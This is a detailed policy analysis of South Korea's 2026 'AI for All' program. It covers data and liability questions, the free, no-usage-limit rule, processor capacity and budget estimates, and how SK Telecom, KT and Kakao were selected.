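The rule is arguably a mistake. An industry source told 장 that a new service would struggle to attract the whole country, and that adding Korean models to portals and apps people already use would be cheaper and more effective. That is surely right for an older person who uses KakaoTalk every day. But the ministry has a reason to want separation. If the AI were absorbed into each company's products, officials would find it hard to tell whether public support was paying for AI for All or for the company's ordinary business. Kakao's design gets most of the benefit of the familiar app, provided that it keeps the accounts separate.

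### Who holds the data and who answers for mistakes

People's data can be used to improve the services only with their consent or after identifying details are removed, and both conditions raise problems. 안 does not say whether people who refuse consent can still use the free service, and consent means little if they can't. Removing identifying details from conversations is difficult. The woman in the example might mention her age, neighbourhood, last employer and an illness, and someone who knows her could recognise her from those details without her name.

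The companies also have a financial reason to use the conversations. In his July report on the announcement, 김 wrote that the companies had to develop their own sources of income and gave the use of people's prompts as an example, but did not explain what that meant. Training a better model on prompts is very different from using them to target advertising at someone who has just asked about debt relief, and the rule Lee described at the briefing covers only training.

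Lee made the companies responsible for leaks and errors, but he was answering a question mainly about data, so it is unclear whether he meant to include applications filed by mistake. In November, 이 reported that experts were calling on the government to decide whether the AI company or the public office is liable when an agent gives wrong information or files something the user did not intend. They also wanted it to decide where users can complain and get compensation.

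Some of these cases would be hard to settle with Lee's answer. If the local government sent the agent an out-of-date income record, the company did nothing wrong by relying on it. The user may not know whom to complain to if an outside developer built the agent that made the mistake. Mistakes by outside developers' agents will become more common if NIPA opens the platforms to those developers as planned.

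Access to official records was just as unsettled. An industry source told 이 that the government had no common standard for which public data and administrative systems the companies' services could use. Public offices said that they could not give private companies wholesale access to personal information, and that each use had to comply with existing law. The AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, does not give an agent a right to anyone's records. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to label its output, and it adds duties such as human oversight for high-impact systems.

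Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the Personal Information Protection Commission, said in September that one-time consent was not enough for AI agents. She said organisations had to keep managing the powers they gave an agent and be able to prove that the agent used them properly. For the rent grant, that would mean a record the woman could read, showing which documents the agent opened and why.

Han and Shin reported that the ministry would respond by completing security checks with Song's commission, the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the state's AI safety institute before the closed beta. It also promised to negotiate data connections with the Interior Ministry and the Ministry of Health and Welfare. Officials then planned to use the beta results to set the rules on data access before the public launch, according to 이. In late November those negotiations were continuing, and NIPA was still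 discussing privacy and safeguards with the three consortia.

That order makes sense for the chatbot, because testing it requires little or no access to official records. It works less well for the public-service agent, because a company can hardly test a grant application before it knows which records the agent may read. If the rules arrive just before launch, the company has almost no time to build and check the connection. Jang had warned in July that the schedule left little time to connect several models and prepare for security, privacy and service failures. Starting with the chatbot and leaving most agents for 2027 is probably safer, although the service would then launch without much of what Bae said would set it apart.

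## Free of charge and without usage limits: what the rule covers

In principle, companies must provide the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent free of charge and without usage limits. They may earn money from specialised services and advanced functions through advertising or paid features. 안 reported these terms after the July briefing. They allow a company to charge for the specialised agent, one of the three services every bid had to include.

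The words "in principle" allow exceptions, but officials did not name any in their published answers. They also did not define "essential", and how much people get for free depends mostly on that definition.

### Which functions are essential

안's article calls the free functions essential (필수) in the text but basic (기본) in a subheading. Answering a question about the weather is basic but hardly essential. Filing a benefit claim is essential to someone who needs the money, but it is one of the hardest things the agent could do, and a company might call it advanced.

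The ministry's descriptions of the two products are a better guide to what must be free. A company would struggle to justify charging for any task in them, such as answering everyday questions or applying for a public service. Whether it could charge for other functions is debatable.

| Feature | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Clearly free | It is the chatbot's main purpose |
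| Benefit application | Clearly free, once the agent can file one | Applying is one of the agent's stated tasks |
| Specialised tax advice | Possibly paid | The rule allows charges for specialised services |
| Summary of a 200-page document | Undefined | The chatbot must help with documents, but no published rule sets a length |
| Image generation | Undefined | The description of the chatbot does not mention images |

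Tax advice could be hard to classify. The science and interior ministries plan to introduce 46 public AI services with 27 public bodies, 31 of them in 2026, and 김동원 lists tax consultation among the examples. A question about a tax return deadline would therefore probably be free. But Asia Business Daily reported that SK Telecom's consortium includes an IT company linked to the tax accountants' association. An agent that used its expertise to prepare the return could carry a fee. Someone who asks about the deadline and then whether she can deduct her rent may move from one service to the other without noticing, and the company would have to tell her before it charged.

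The rule mentions advertising only for specialised and advanced functions, which suggests that ordinary answers should carry none. No official has said so explicitly, and answers are hard to separate from advertising when a service has shops as partners. Suppose someone asks KT's chatbot which washing machine to buy and it shows offers from Danawa, the price-comparison site. That is a useful answer to an ordinary question, but it is also an advertisement if a shop paid for its place in the list.

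### Queues, slower answers and weaker models

The Korean wording bans limits on the amount of use (이용량), so a company would clearly break the rule by telling someone to come back tomorrow. At busy times, a company could instead put people in a queue, slow down answers, switch to a smaller model or shorten the context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). None of these measures caps the number of questions, and officials have not said whether the rule permits them.

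Some of these measures would defeat the rule's purpose if a company took them far enough. A 500-token answer takes 10 seconds at 50 tokens a second and 100 seconds at 5. At the lower speed, a user could still ask unlimited questions but would probably go back to ChatGPT.

A weaker model is harder to notice than a usage limit. The rule can't reasonably ban small models, because the ministry expects companies to use them for easy requests. It becomes a problem when a company chooses the model based on how busy the service is rather than how hard the question is. NIPA could test for this by sending the same questions at 4 a.m. and 9 p.m. and comparing the answers.

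Companies need some protection against abuse. A program that drew text from the chatbot at 50 tokens a second all day would use 4.3 million tokens, the same as 864 people who each receive ten 500-token answers. A sensible reading of "in principle" would let a company block such programs, but the company would need to distinguish them from people who use the chatbot a lot.

### The difference from foreign free plans

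Asia Business Daily contrasts the rule with the practice of global AI companies, which steer people towards a paid plan once their use passes a certain limit. Neither the newspaper nor the government's English notice, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, gives figures for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Such limits vary by model and feature and change often, so a comparison of numbers would soon be out of date. The more lasting difference is that foreign companies can reduce their free allowances whenever they like, while companies in AI for All have agreed not to limit the use of essential functions.

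The rule helps heavy users most, although the program is aimed particularly at people who barely use AI. Someone who asks four short questions a day will probably seldom reach a foreign chatbot's limit, while someone who works with it for hours may reach it every day. Nam (2026) warned in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that free and unlimited access could also attract heavy workloads from people who now pay for AI.

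The comparison also depends on what a foreign chatbot does once a user reaches its limit. If it switches to a weaker model instead of stopping, and an AI for All service uses a weaker model whenever the service is busy, users of both may have much the same experience in the evening.

### Who can use it

Sources use both "citizens" and "residents" for the people eligible. The Next Web says the service is for "all 52 million residents" but writes "citizens" in its headline. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) uses both "every resident" and "every citizen." The English notice's phrase "anyone in the country" would include foreign residents, but the notice is short and may not reproduce the condition in the bidding guide.

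In practice, foreigners' access will probably depend on how people sign in. A chatbot that requires no proof of identity would be open to them regardless of the rule. One that requires a Korean phone number would exclude some of them. The public-service agent has to identify people before it can handle their documents.

SK Telecom plans to offer AI by phone call and text message for people who do not use apps, but the published plans do not say whether "free" covers the cost of those calls and messages. Any charge would fall mainly on the older users whom SK Telecom wants to attract this way.

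### How many people the processors could serve

On 17 July, Nam estimated that one operator with 256 B200 processors could answer about 51,000 people at the same time. The estimate uses an Nvidia benchmark in which one B200 generates about 10,000 output tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. If each person receives 50 tokens a second, one B200 can answer 200 people at once.

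Far more people than that can use the service in a day, because each waits only briefly for an answer. Nam assumed that each user asks four questions a day and gets 500-token answers, which take 40 seconds in total to generate. If peak demand is six times the daily average, the 256 processors could serve about 18.4 million daily users.

Nam expected two operators with 256 processors each. The ministry chose three, and two of them get only 128 each. On the same assumptions, 128 processors would be enough for about 9.2 million daily users.

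People may well ask more than four questions once there is no limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 21 million people, roughly the number who use generative AI without paying according to Edaily, each receive ten answers of 500 tokens a day. They would need 105 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second. If the load were spread evenly over all 512 processors, each would have to generate about 2,400 tokens a second on average, and 7,100 when demand is three times the average.

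| Daily users | Tokens a day | Per processor per second, average | At three times the average | At six times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 billion | 1,100 | 3,400 | 6,800 |
| 21 million | 105 billion | 2,400 | 7,100 | 14,200 |
| 51 million | 255 billion | 5,800 | 17,300 | 34,600 |

At Nvidia's 10,000 tokens a second, the processors could serve 21 million people with the lower peak but not with Nam's sixfold peak. They could not serve the whole population with either. They could serve 10 million users, which may be the most relevant row at first. *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* (박, 2026) gives the program's target as at least 10 million monthly users. The number on a typical day would be lower, since a monthly count includes people who open the service only once.

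Assuming that demand is spread evenly across all the processors is optimistic, because the consortia do not share them. If each consortium served 7 million of the 21 million people, the two with 128 processors each would need about 9,500 tokens a second from each processor at three times average demand. The consortium with 256 would need half as many per processor.

The benchmark may be too favourable. Nam pointed out that some Korean companies are developing models with more than 500 billion parameters, which could sharply reduce the number of users per processor. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 500 billion. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size does not fit into the memory of a single B200, so several processors must work together on each answer. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their speed need not fall in proportion to their size. But if each processor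 produced only 3,000 tokens a second, all 512 could serve only about 8.8 million people in the example with the lower peak.

SK Telecom has also released a model with 7 billion parameters, which can serve more people with fewer processors. A company that promises unlimited use therefore has a reason to send as many questions as possible to its smallest model, including some that need a more capable one. Nam doubted that small models could handle complex questions or public services well.

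Longer outputs could add even more to the computing load than larger models. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each 500-token answer, serving the 21 million users takes five times as many tokens. Each processor would have to average nearly 12,000 tokens a second, which exceeds the benchmark figure even without peaks in demand. Long conversations also add work because the model must process earlier messages as well as write new ones.

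The 512 processors could probably support a popular chatbot that gives short answers from a medium-sized model, but are unlikely to support unlimited use of a large reasoning model by most of the country.

### The ministry's reply

Officials never claimed that the 512 processors could do that. Lee, the ministry official, told the July briefing that the ministry had discussed the number with companies beforehand. He said the processors lent in 2026 were for building and launching services from existing models, and that support for running them would come later.

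That is a fair answer to the capacity criticism, but budget support does not start until 2027, 17 days after the launch. Until then, the companies have to serve all users with the borrowed processors and whatever they add themselves. Nam reported that they must estimate their own traffic and make matching investments. They could not learn much about national demand from the beta, because it was to start with a restricted group of users in October, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*.

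From 2027, whether the service is affordable to run depends on money as well as processors. An official at an AI service company told Nam that it was unclear how the companies would cover the cost of tokens. The 250 billion won planned for 2027 comes to about 12,000 won for each of 21 million users, or 1,000 won a month. That could cover much of the cost of someone who asks a few short questions a day, but much less of the cost of someone who uses an agent for hours.

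### Prices, advertising and the president's objection

None of the consortia had announced a price, an advertising plan or a usage limit by early December. The plans that 안 and 정 described in August concern features, models and partners. *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* (서, 2026) added details in September about how people would reach the services. *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) reported the services' names and launch date from the ministry's announcement of 2 December. None of these reports mentions cost. Kakao's planned marketplace, where other companies can distribute specialised agents, seems a natural place for paid features, but Kakao has not said it will charge there.

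The strongest challenge to the rule came from President Lee Jae Myung. On 1 December, two weeks before the launch, he told the cabinet that a free service was "not very desirable" and asked for a way to avoid burdening people without making it free. *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) reports his view that people undervalue free things, so they should pay something even if they get the money back. He also argued that companies receiving a fixed amount of support have no reason to work hard. At the same meeting, Bae, the science minister, had named free access as the service's first advantage.

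One option is to charge a subscription and refund it in local currency, which people can spend only in a particular area. This would break the no-fee rule as written, even if the refund covered the whole price. People would have to pay first, which is hardest for those with the least money, and anyone who didn't claim the refund would have paid for the service.

President Lee also suggested giving people coupons, so that companies would earn more if more people chose them. A coupon for a month's subscription could preserve unlimited use. But the company would earn the same from every subscriber, however much they used the service, and heavy users would cost it money, so it would have a reason to slow them down. A coupon for a fixed number of tokens would remove that incentive, but it would also limit usage.

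Bae also proposed a "data dividend" that would give larger rewards to people who use the service more, because their use produces training data. He suggested paying for shared data in mileage points. Combined with free and unlimited use, such rewards would encourage people to generate text they do not need, perhaps with automated programs. A cap on the rewards would prevent most of this without limiting anyone's use.

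These were ideas for ministries to study, and no decision to change the rule had been made by 6 December. Pressure to charge will probably grow anyway. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote in July that the state would bear the early risk and withdraw once the market could sustain itself, 최 reported. Under the current rule, a company that loses state support still cannot charge for ordinary questions. But unless the ministry defines "essential" and keeps the definition current, the company can label each new feature "advanced" and leave the free chatbot much as it was in 2026.

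## What the government provides through 2030, and on what terms

When they applied, bidders knew how many processors the government was offering for 2026 but not what it would provide after that. The cabinet did not approve an amount for 2027 until 1 September, four days after the ministry chose the winners. The government has published no amounts for 2028 to 2030.

| Period | Processors | Other support | How firm it is |
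|---|---|---|---|
| From the agreement to December 2026 | 512 B200s on loan | None reported | Announced in the call |
| 2027 | 170 billion won for leasing, or about 2,000 B200s | 10 billion won per consortium, plus 50 billion won to expand agents | Proposed in September; the National Assembly passed the overall budget on 2 December |
| 2028 to 2030 | No published number | No published amount | Depends on each year's budget |

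### Dividing and using the 512 processors

The ministry planned to give two winners 256 processors each. If there were three winners, the top-ranked company would get 256 and the other two 128 each, which is what happened. The ministry could adjust these numbers based on the companies' stated needs and evaluation results, 안 reported from the July briefing.

This division rewards the consortium with the better proposal, which may not attract the most users. If a consortium with 128 processors drew twice as many users as the one with 256, each of its processors would have to serve four times as many users. Officials have not said whether they would move processors between consortia after the launch.

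Under the call, the government offers only Nvidia processors, although two winners have Korean chip designers as partners. Asia Business Daily lists FuriosaAI in Kakao's consortium and Rebellions in KT's. The 2027 leasing money might not be limited to Nvidia chips, since the ministry uses the B200 only to gauge how much it could rent.

Someone at the briefing asked whether companies could use the processors for upgrades or training when few people were using the service. Lee, the ministry official, did not want to restrict the processors to inference (running a finished model to answer users). He thought the ministry should allow some development and upgrading, but did not mention training. The ministry would settle the exact scope later.

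Upgrading a service can easily involve training. For example, a company might adjust a Korean model using benefit questions that the model answered badly. Lee's description seems to cover that, but it probably doesn't cover training the company's next foundation model at night for sale to other customers.

Permission to train models on idle processors could be worth a lot to the companies. If peak demand is six times the average, as Nam assumed, and the processors have just enough capacity for the peak, five sixths of that capacity is idle on average. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage already receive processors for training through the independent foundation model project, so a loose rule would give them a second supply from the state. A strict rule would waste capacity the government has already paid for. The ministry could allow training only for models the service uses, but it would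 then have to check what each job was for, and a record of how busy a processor was does not show that.

### What the loan is worth

The ministry has not put a price on the 512 processors, but a figure from the model competition allows an estimate. Choi Dong-won, the ministry official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said renting processors for that competition would cost about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won for all three teams. 안 puts the number of processors rented at about 1,000 but does not make clear whether that is for each team or shared among all three.

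Each team almost certainly gets 1,000 processors, rather than a share of 1,000 split among the three teams. At 1,000 per team, one processor costs about 6.7 million won a month, or 80 million won a year. That is close to the price in the 2027 plan for AI for All, where 170 billion won for about 2,000 B200s comes to 85 million won each. If the three teams shared 1,000, each processor would cost 240 million won a year, and the 2027 money would rent only about 700.

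At 6.7 million won a month each, the use of the 512 processors is worth about 3.4 billion won a month. That adds up to nearly 14 billion won from early September, when the ministry planned to sign the agreements, to the end of December. The share of the consortium with 256 processors is worth about 6.8 billion won, and the shares of the other two are worth about 3.4 billion won each. The estimate assumes that the companies had all their processors from the start and that the price is the same for small and large orders. It measures what the companies would have had to pay, which may differ from what the loan costs the government.

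The loan is small compared with the 250 billion won planned for 2027. It makes up about 5% of the support for the two years combined, so the ministry would still have most of the money if a service failed in its first weeks.

### The 2027 budget

According to Han and Shin, the 250 billion won consists of 170 billion won for leasing processors, 30 billion won in direct funding and 50 billion won for expanding agents. The direct funding is 10 billion won per consortium. Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026) gives the same amount from a ministry document that a lawmaker's office obtained, but calls it operating costs.

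A consortium's 10 billion won would lease only about 118 B200s for a year. Its share of the leasing money matters far more because it would average 57 billion won, but the reports do not cover how the ministry will divide that money. The ministry could keep the 2026 ratio, split the money equally or allocate it in proportion to users. It is also unclear whether the 2,000 processors include the 512 already on loan, and whether all of them will be available in January.

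Kim and Han reported in July that support from 2027 would cover the cost of developing individual agents as well as inference. The 50 billion won is consistent with that report. Some of it may go to companies outside the three consortia, since the government wants other Korean developers to add their own agents to the platforms.

Gong, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, called the budget sufficient. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, he said 2,000 B200s could serve about 10 million daily users. That is 5,000 users per processor, while Nam's estimate from July works out at about 72,000. Gong may have assumed larger models, longer answers or more work by agents, but he did not explain his figure. By his ratio, the 512 processors on loan in 2026 could serve only about 2.6 million people a day. That might be enough at first, because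 the target for the end of 2026 is 5 million monthly users, according to Han and Shin.

By Gong's ratio, each additional million daily users would need another 200 processors, which would cost about 17 billion won a year to lease. With 20 million daily users, leasing alone would cost about 340 billion won a year, well over the whole budget for 2027. Companies are not allowed to limit use of the essential functions, and no published rule establishes who pays if demand exceeds the plan.

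The money entered the government's proposal through the citizen-participation budget, for which members of the public suggest projects and a citizens' panel votes for those it prefers. AI for All accounts for 83% of that budget. *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* (손, 2026) also lists a separate sum of about 20 billion won from the education ministry for shared AI subscriptions for university students.

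### What the National Assembly approved

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The ministry's total is 29.7 trillion won, 81.5 billion won more than proposed, and the ministry named AI for All among its priorities (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). Neither that article nor *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) gives a final amount for the program.

Lawmakers probably kept the 250 billion won, since the ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won. But that figure is rounded. The proposal was for 9.42 trillion won, so if lawmakers had cut about 70 billion won from AI for All alone, the total would still round to 9.4 trillion.

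During the budget review, the National Assembly Budget Office listed AI for All as similar to two other government projects, one of them the Interior Ministry's AI version of 국민비서. It also thought the public-service agent closely resembled what a new unit of civil servants in the science ministry was developing. But the opposition wanted to cancel the new unit's 6.8 billion won in funding, as 서 reported in November. Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition lawmaker, argued that the unit duplicated work the government was already doing with private companies, including AI for All.

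### Five years, or four years and four months

Asia Business Daily reports that support runs "for a five-year period" from the signing of the agreement to 31 December 2030. If the agreement is signed in early September 2026, though, that period is a little under four years and four months.

Officials most likely counted the five years as budget years. South Korea's budget year is the calendar year, and the support falls in five of them, from 2026 to 2030. No official has confirmed this in the published reports, but the fixed end date makes it hard to read "five years" any other way. A company that planned for sixty months of support would be about eight months short.

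The agreement can commit the ministry to supporting the companies until 2030, but the amount is less certain because the National Assembly approves the money one year at a time. If it approved 250 billion won every year from 2027 to 2030, the total would be 1 trillion won. This is only an illustration, because growing use would raise the cost and the planned withdrawal of support would lower it.

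The number of processors the government provides depends on the annual budget. The 2027 proposal roughly quadrupled it, but a later budget could as easily reduce it. Some other terms, such as the refusal to fund foreign models, hold regardless of the budget.

### The annual review and the threat of replacement

Lee told the briefing that it would be undesirable to keep supporting a weak service just because the government had once selected it. But he said only that replacing a company was something to consider.

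Replacement is only an idea, at least in public. Lee gave no minimum number of users and did not say whether the ministry would count them by the day or the month, or whether a company could appeal or have a year to improve. The agreements may be more specific. NIPA has tied a second year of support to the first year's evaluation in another program, so some link between results and money would be normal.

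A review at the end of 2026 could establish very little about users, because the services would have been open to the public for only 17 days and many people would have tried them out of curiosity. The first review based on a full year of use would come around the start of 2028.

Replacing a company at that point would be slow. The 2026 schedule allowed about five months between the call and the planned launch. At the same pace, a company chosen through a call in January 2028 would launch in June and have two and a half years of support left to win users from two established services. It would be simpler to drop the weak service and give its processors to the other two. The government would still have the competition it wanted, since it always planned for two or three platforms.

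Reducing a company's share of the leasing money is milder than replacing the company, and the ministry can do it every year when it divides the money. If the ministry based the split on user numbers, each company would have a reason to attract more users. The 10 billion won in direct funding creates no such incentive, because every consortium gets the same amount. President Lee objected to this kind of fixed payment on 1 December.

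### How support is supposed to end

The government has published no date for starting its planned withdrawal of support and no level of revenue that would trigger it.

The companies may earn money from advertising and paid extras, although 김 reported in July that they have to discuss their business models for advanced functions first. At 170 billion won for 10 million daily users, the processors cost 17,000 won per user per year. About 9% of people who use generative AI in South Korea pay for it, based on figures in Kim and Han. If the same share of AI for All's daily users paid for extras, each would have to spend about 16,000 won a month to cover the processors alone. Cheaper processors or more efficient models would lower this amount, but longer answers and heavier use of agents would raise it.

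The way the government reduces support also affects whether companies try to earn revenue. If it cut support by one won for every won of revenue, a company would gain nothing from selling a paid feature until its support ran out. If it cut half a won instead, the company would keep some of the gain. A schedule fixed in advance, such as a quarter less each year, would not penalize revenue, but it would cut support even for a company whose service was popular but earned little.

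Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김동원 that public bodies should buy commercial Korean AI services and keep their own development of public chatbots to a minimum. He was commenting on the 2027 AI budget as a whole. He worries that state-built services would take business from private companies, and thinks purchases would give start-ups a sales record to show other customers. His criticism applies only partly to AI for All, because private companies build and run it. But a subsidised free chatbot can still hurt small Korean companies that sell chatbots and are outside the three consortia. Government purchases could also give the winners some income that does not depend on charging the public.

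### What happens to users if a company leaves

In their published answers, officials do not say how much notice a company must give in this case or whether it must let people move their conversations and settings to another service. The companies store the data themselves, so the ministry could not simply pass it to a successor.

Having three services limits the damage, because someone who loses one chatbot can start using another the same day, though without her old conversations. Losing the public-service agent could be worse if she has an application in progress, because the office might send its reply to a service that no longer exists. Requiring every application to appear in the user's Government24 account as well would solve most of this problem.

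The reports do not say whether the ban on fees and usage limits continues after the government's support stops at the end of 2030. If the ban ends then too, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao could start charging for ordinary questions in January 2031. The government justified the program partly by the risk that foreign companies would do the same. It would have more influence over the three Korean companies than over foreign ones, but no published rule would stop the three from charging.

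## Applying, being scored and being selected

Companies had 36 days to prepare a bid, and the ministry then needed only ten to choose the winners.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The ministry opens the call |
| 21 July | The ministry and NIPA brief bidders in Seoul |
| 4 August | News of a one-week extension |
| 11 August, 5 p.m. | Original deadline |
| 18 August, 5 p.m. | The call closes with six bids |
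| 21 August | Bidders learn the results of the written evaluation |
| 27 August | Date set for the five remaining bidders' presentations |
| 28 August | The ministry announces three winners |

The ministry extended the deadline because some rules on personal data had changed, according to 김미정 (2026) in *정부, '모두의 AI' 공모 일주일 연장…연내 출시는 유지*. The article does not identify the rules, but they could affect a bid considerably, since the winners would be storing users' data.

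The companies seem to have needed the extra week. On 9 August, two days before the original deadline, 박 reported that only the software company ESTsoft had a consortium nearly in place. SK Telecom, KT, Kakao and others were still recruiting partners.

The one-week extension of the deadline mostly shortened the evaluation. 김미정 had expected it to leave the winners less time to build their services, because the launch date stayed the same. The ministry had always meant to choose the winners in August, and the original deadline would have given it up to 20 days to do so. It announced the result before 10 a.m. on the day after the presentations, which left little time to check what the bidders had promised.

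### Who could bid

Asia Business Daily describes AI for All as a project for private companies with experience developing public services. If this was a formal condition, the ministry applied it loosely, since MKD, a start-up that sells AI software to businesses, passed the document check and reached the written evaluation.

A company could bid alone or lead a consortium, and it did not need its own model or a partner that developed one. Kim Myung-sun, a NIPA official, told the July briefing that there was no restriction on which public bodies or client organisations a consortium could include. In the published answers, Kim put more weight on whether the group could launch a full service by the end of December. The public education broadcaster EBS later joined KT, Seoul National University Hospital joined Kakao, and the Korea Productivity Center joined ESTsoft.

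NIPA had not yet decided whether a company could belong to two consortia. Lee Myeon-seong, who leads its AI for All team, thought this might be acceptable if the services were different, but he could not yet tell bidders what would happen if both consortia won. The problem does not seem to have come up. The six bids involved 62 companies and institutions, and no name appears twice in the lists Asia Business Daily published. Some corporate groups did have companies in two consortia, with Shinhan Bank in Kakao's and Shinhan Card in SK Telecom's.

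Kim also told bidders that including a Korean chip maker in their consortium could earn them credit for contributing to the Korean AI ecosystem. That scoring category also covered other contributions, so a chip partner probably made only a small difference, and SK Telecom won without one.

### How the points were divided

Each of the two rounds was worth 100 points, with a small bonus in the second, according to 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논*.

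| Round | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Competitiveness of the AI models and the service | 40 |
| Written | Use of processors and plan for running the infrastructure | 30 |
| Written | Service development plan | 30 |
| Presentation | Convenience, and strategy for winning and keeping users | 50 |
| Presentation | Quality and stability | 30 |
| Presentation | Contribution to the Korean AI ecosystem | 20 |
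| Presentation | Bonus for company matching | Up to 3 |

The written round worked mainly as a filter. A ministry official told 서 and colleagues that evaluators had judged whether each bid was suitable, mostly on technical grounds. Five bidders passed and MKD failed. The ministry has not published a pass mark or the reason MKD failed.

The official's description suggests that the written scores did not carry over, though the reports don't confirm this. If the scores did not carry over, the ranking depended entirely on the presentations, and a company with an unusually good model would have gained little from the 40 points for models and services once it had passed the written stage.

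The ministry showed bidders the criteria for the presentation round beforehand, at the July briefing. Of the 100 points, 50 were for convenience and users, 30 for quality and 20 for the ecosystem. A bidder that got 30 points for convenience and users and full marks for everything else would score 80. A bidder that got 45 for convenience and users could match that score with only 22 for quality and 13 for the ecosystem.

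김동원 concluded that the ministry had given more weight to spreading the service than to model performance, which favoured telecom and platform companies with large audiences. That seems right, although the heading covered more than existing reach, and a newcomer could have scored well with a service that was very easy to use. But evaluators would have had to guess how many users a newcomer might attract, while Kakao already had tens of millions.

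The weighting suits the aim of reaching 10 million users better than the aim of strengthening Korean model developers, since a developer with no audience of its own had a poor chance of leading a winning bid.

Claims about reach also need care. According to 김동원, KT's partners have a combined total of more than 60 million users. South Korea has about 52 million people, so that figure almost certainly counts many people more than once, such as those who buy clothes on Musinsa and watch EBS lessons.

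Quality was harder to judge. The presentation included a video of a prototype, and according to Han, the evaluators assessed the bidders' plans for ensuring quality and stability. A company chooses which questions appear in its video, so the video can show that a function exists but not how often it fails. The evaluators would have learned more by putting the same few hundred questions to all five prototypes, if the prototypes were ready for that.

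The bonus depended on the scale of "company matching" (기업 매칭). In Korean support programs, this usually means money or other resources that companies contribute alongside the state, and it probably does here too. If so, AI for All rewarded private contributions, whether or not it also required a minimum. But Kim used the same expression at the briefing when answering a question about partner organisations, so the bonus may have been for partnerships. Though small, a three-point bonus could separate two bidders with similar scores.

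The procedure also included a review of project costs. According to Money Today, the ministry lent processors because it had no budget for the program in 2026. The review therefore presumably dealt with the companies' own spending and the processors they had requested. The ministry has not published the review's outcome.

### The six bids

| Lead | Models | Main partners | Route to users |
|---|---|---|---|
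| SK Telecom | A.X K2, Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Liner, Elice Group, Tmap Mobility, Shinhan Card | App, web, phone calls and text messages |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | Upstage, Motif Technologies, Daum, Rebellions, EBS | Own app, Daum portal, Genie TV and partners' sites |
| Kakao | Kanana, EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, LG Uplus, Seoul National University Hospital, FuriosaAI | KakaoTalk and a phone service |
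| ESTsoft | Not reported | Megazone, Wisenut, Polaris Office, Korea Productivity Center | Not reported |
| MKD | Own model | None | Keural, its AI platform for businesses |
| Xenon | Not reported | None | XENA, its AI portal for consumers |

The three winners' consortia were much larger than the others. SK Telecom had 19 partners, KT 16 and Kakao 14, while ESTsoft had seven. 안 and 정 reported that SK Telecom also signed agreements with 11 organisations outside its consortium.

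ESTsoft based its case on its experience with widely used Korean software, including the ALTools utilities and the ALYac antivirus program. Its partners added cloud computing, security and office software. These skills were reasonable for building a chatbot, but they gave ESTsoft no way of reaching people comparable to KakaoTalk or a mobile network.

Xenon already had a portal close to what the ministry wanted. XENA, which had been running since May, gives consumers access to various AI services in one place. A company official said Xenon could quickly convert it into an AI for All service (남, 2026, *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*). This was an advantage because the launch was due in December. But Xenon was bidding alone, and serving a whole country is much harder than running a portal for early users.

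MKD's chief executive, Kim Min-geun, thought his company's business platform, Keural, was similar enough to the program to justify a bid. Keural answers questions and organises documents using an organisation's internal data. Much of that technology would carry over to a public chatbot, but it would not help much with finding several million users in a few months.

### How the 30% rule encouraged alliances

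Every bidder with its own model still needed other companies' Korean models for at least 30% of the service, and an alliance with a model developer was an obvious way to get them. An alliance also gave Kakao and KT a fallback if the ministry decided that Kanana or Mi:dm did not meet the independence criteria, because a partner's qualifying model could take over the required half of the service.

LG AI Research, Upstage and Motif, the developers that joined Kakao and KT, were good partners because all three had reached the last four of the model competition. According to 박, KT and Kakao badly wanted to win AI for All after losing early in that competition.

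Kakao's alliance with LG surprised the press. On the afternoon of 18 August, 서 still listed LG Uplus, the country's third mobile carrier, as the leader of a separate consortium. The ministry's list that evening showed LG Uplus in Kakao's group, along with LG AI Research, LG CNS and LG Electronics. The alliance removed a competitor and gave Kakao a strong outside model and a way to reach people by phone.

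SK Telecom did not need an alliance to comply. It plans to use models from Upstage, Motif and LG AI Research, which all belong to rival consortia (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). It can do this because some of their models are open source.

Consortium membership must therefore offer more than permission to use a model. A partner can help adapt its model, fix problems under heavy use and perhaps supply unpublished versions. KT's plan, for example, names Upstage's Solar Pro 4, while SK Telecom's names Solar Open 2. A formal partnership may also have looked better under the ecosystem heading than downloading the developer's model.

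The rule spread the work less widely than the long partner lists suggest. All the outside models named in the winners' plans come from Upstage, Motif and LG AI Research. AI for All gives these three more users but does little for smaller developers. KT's group includes two other AI companies, NC AI and Saltlux. In *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동*, 이 (2026) expected KT to combine its partners' models with its own, but the plans reported on 28 August include no models from NC AI or Saltlux.

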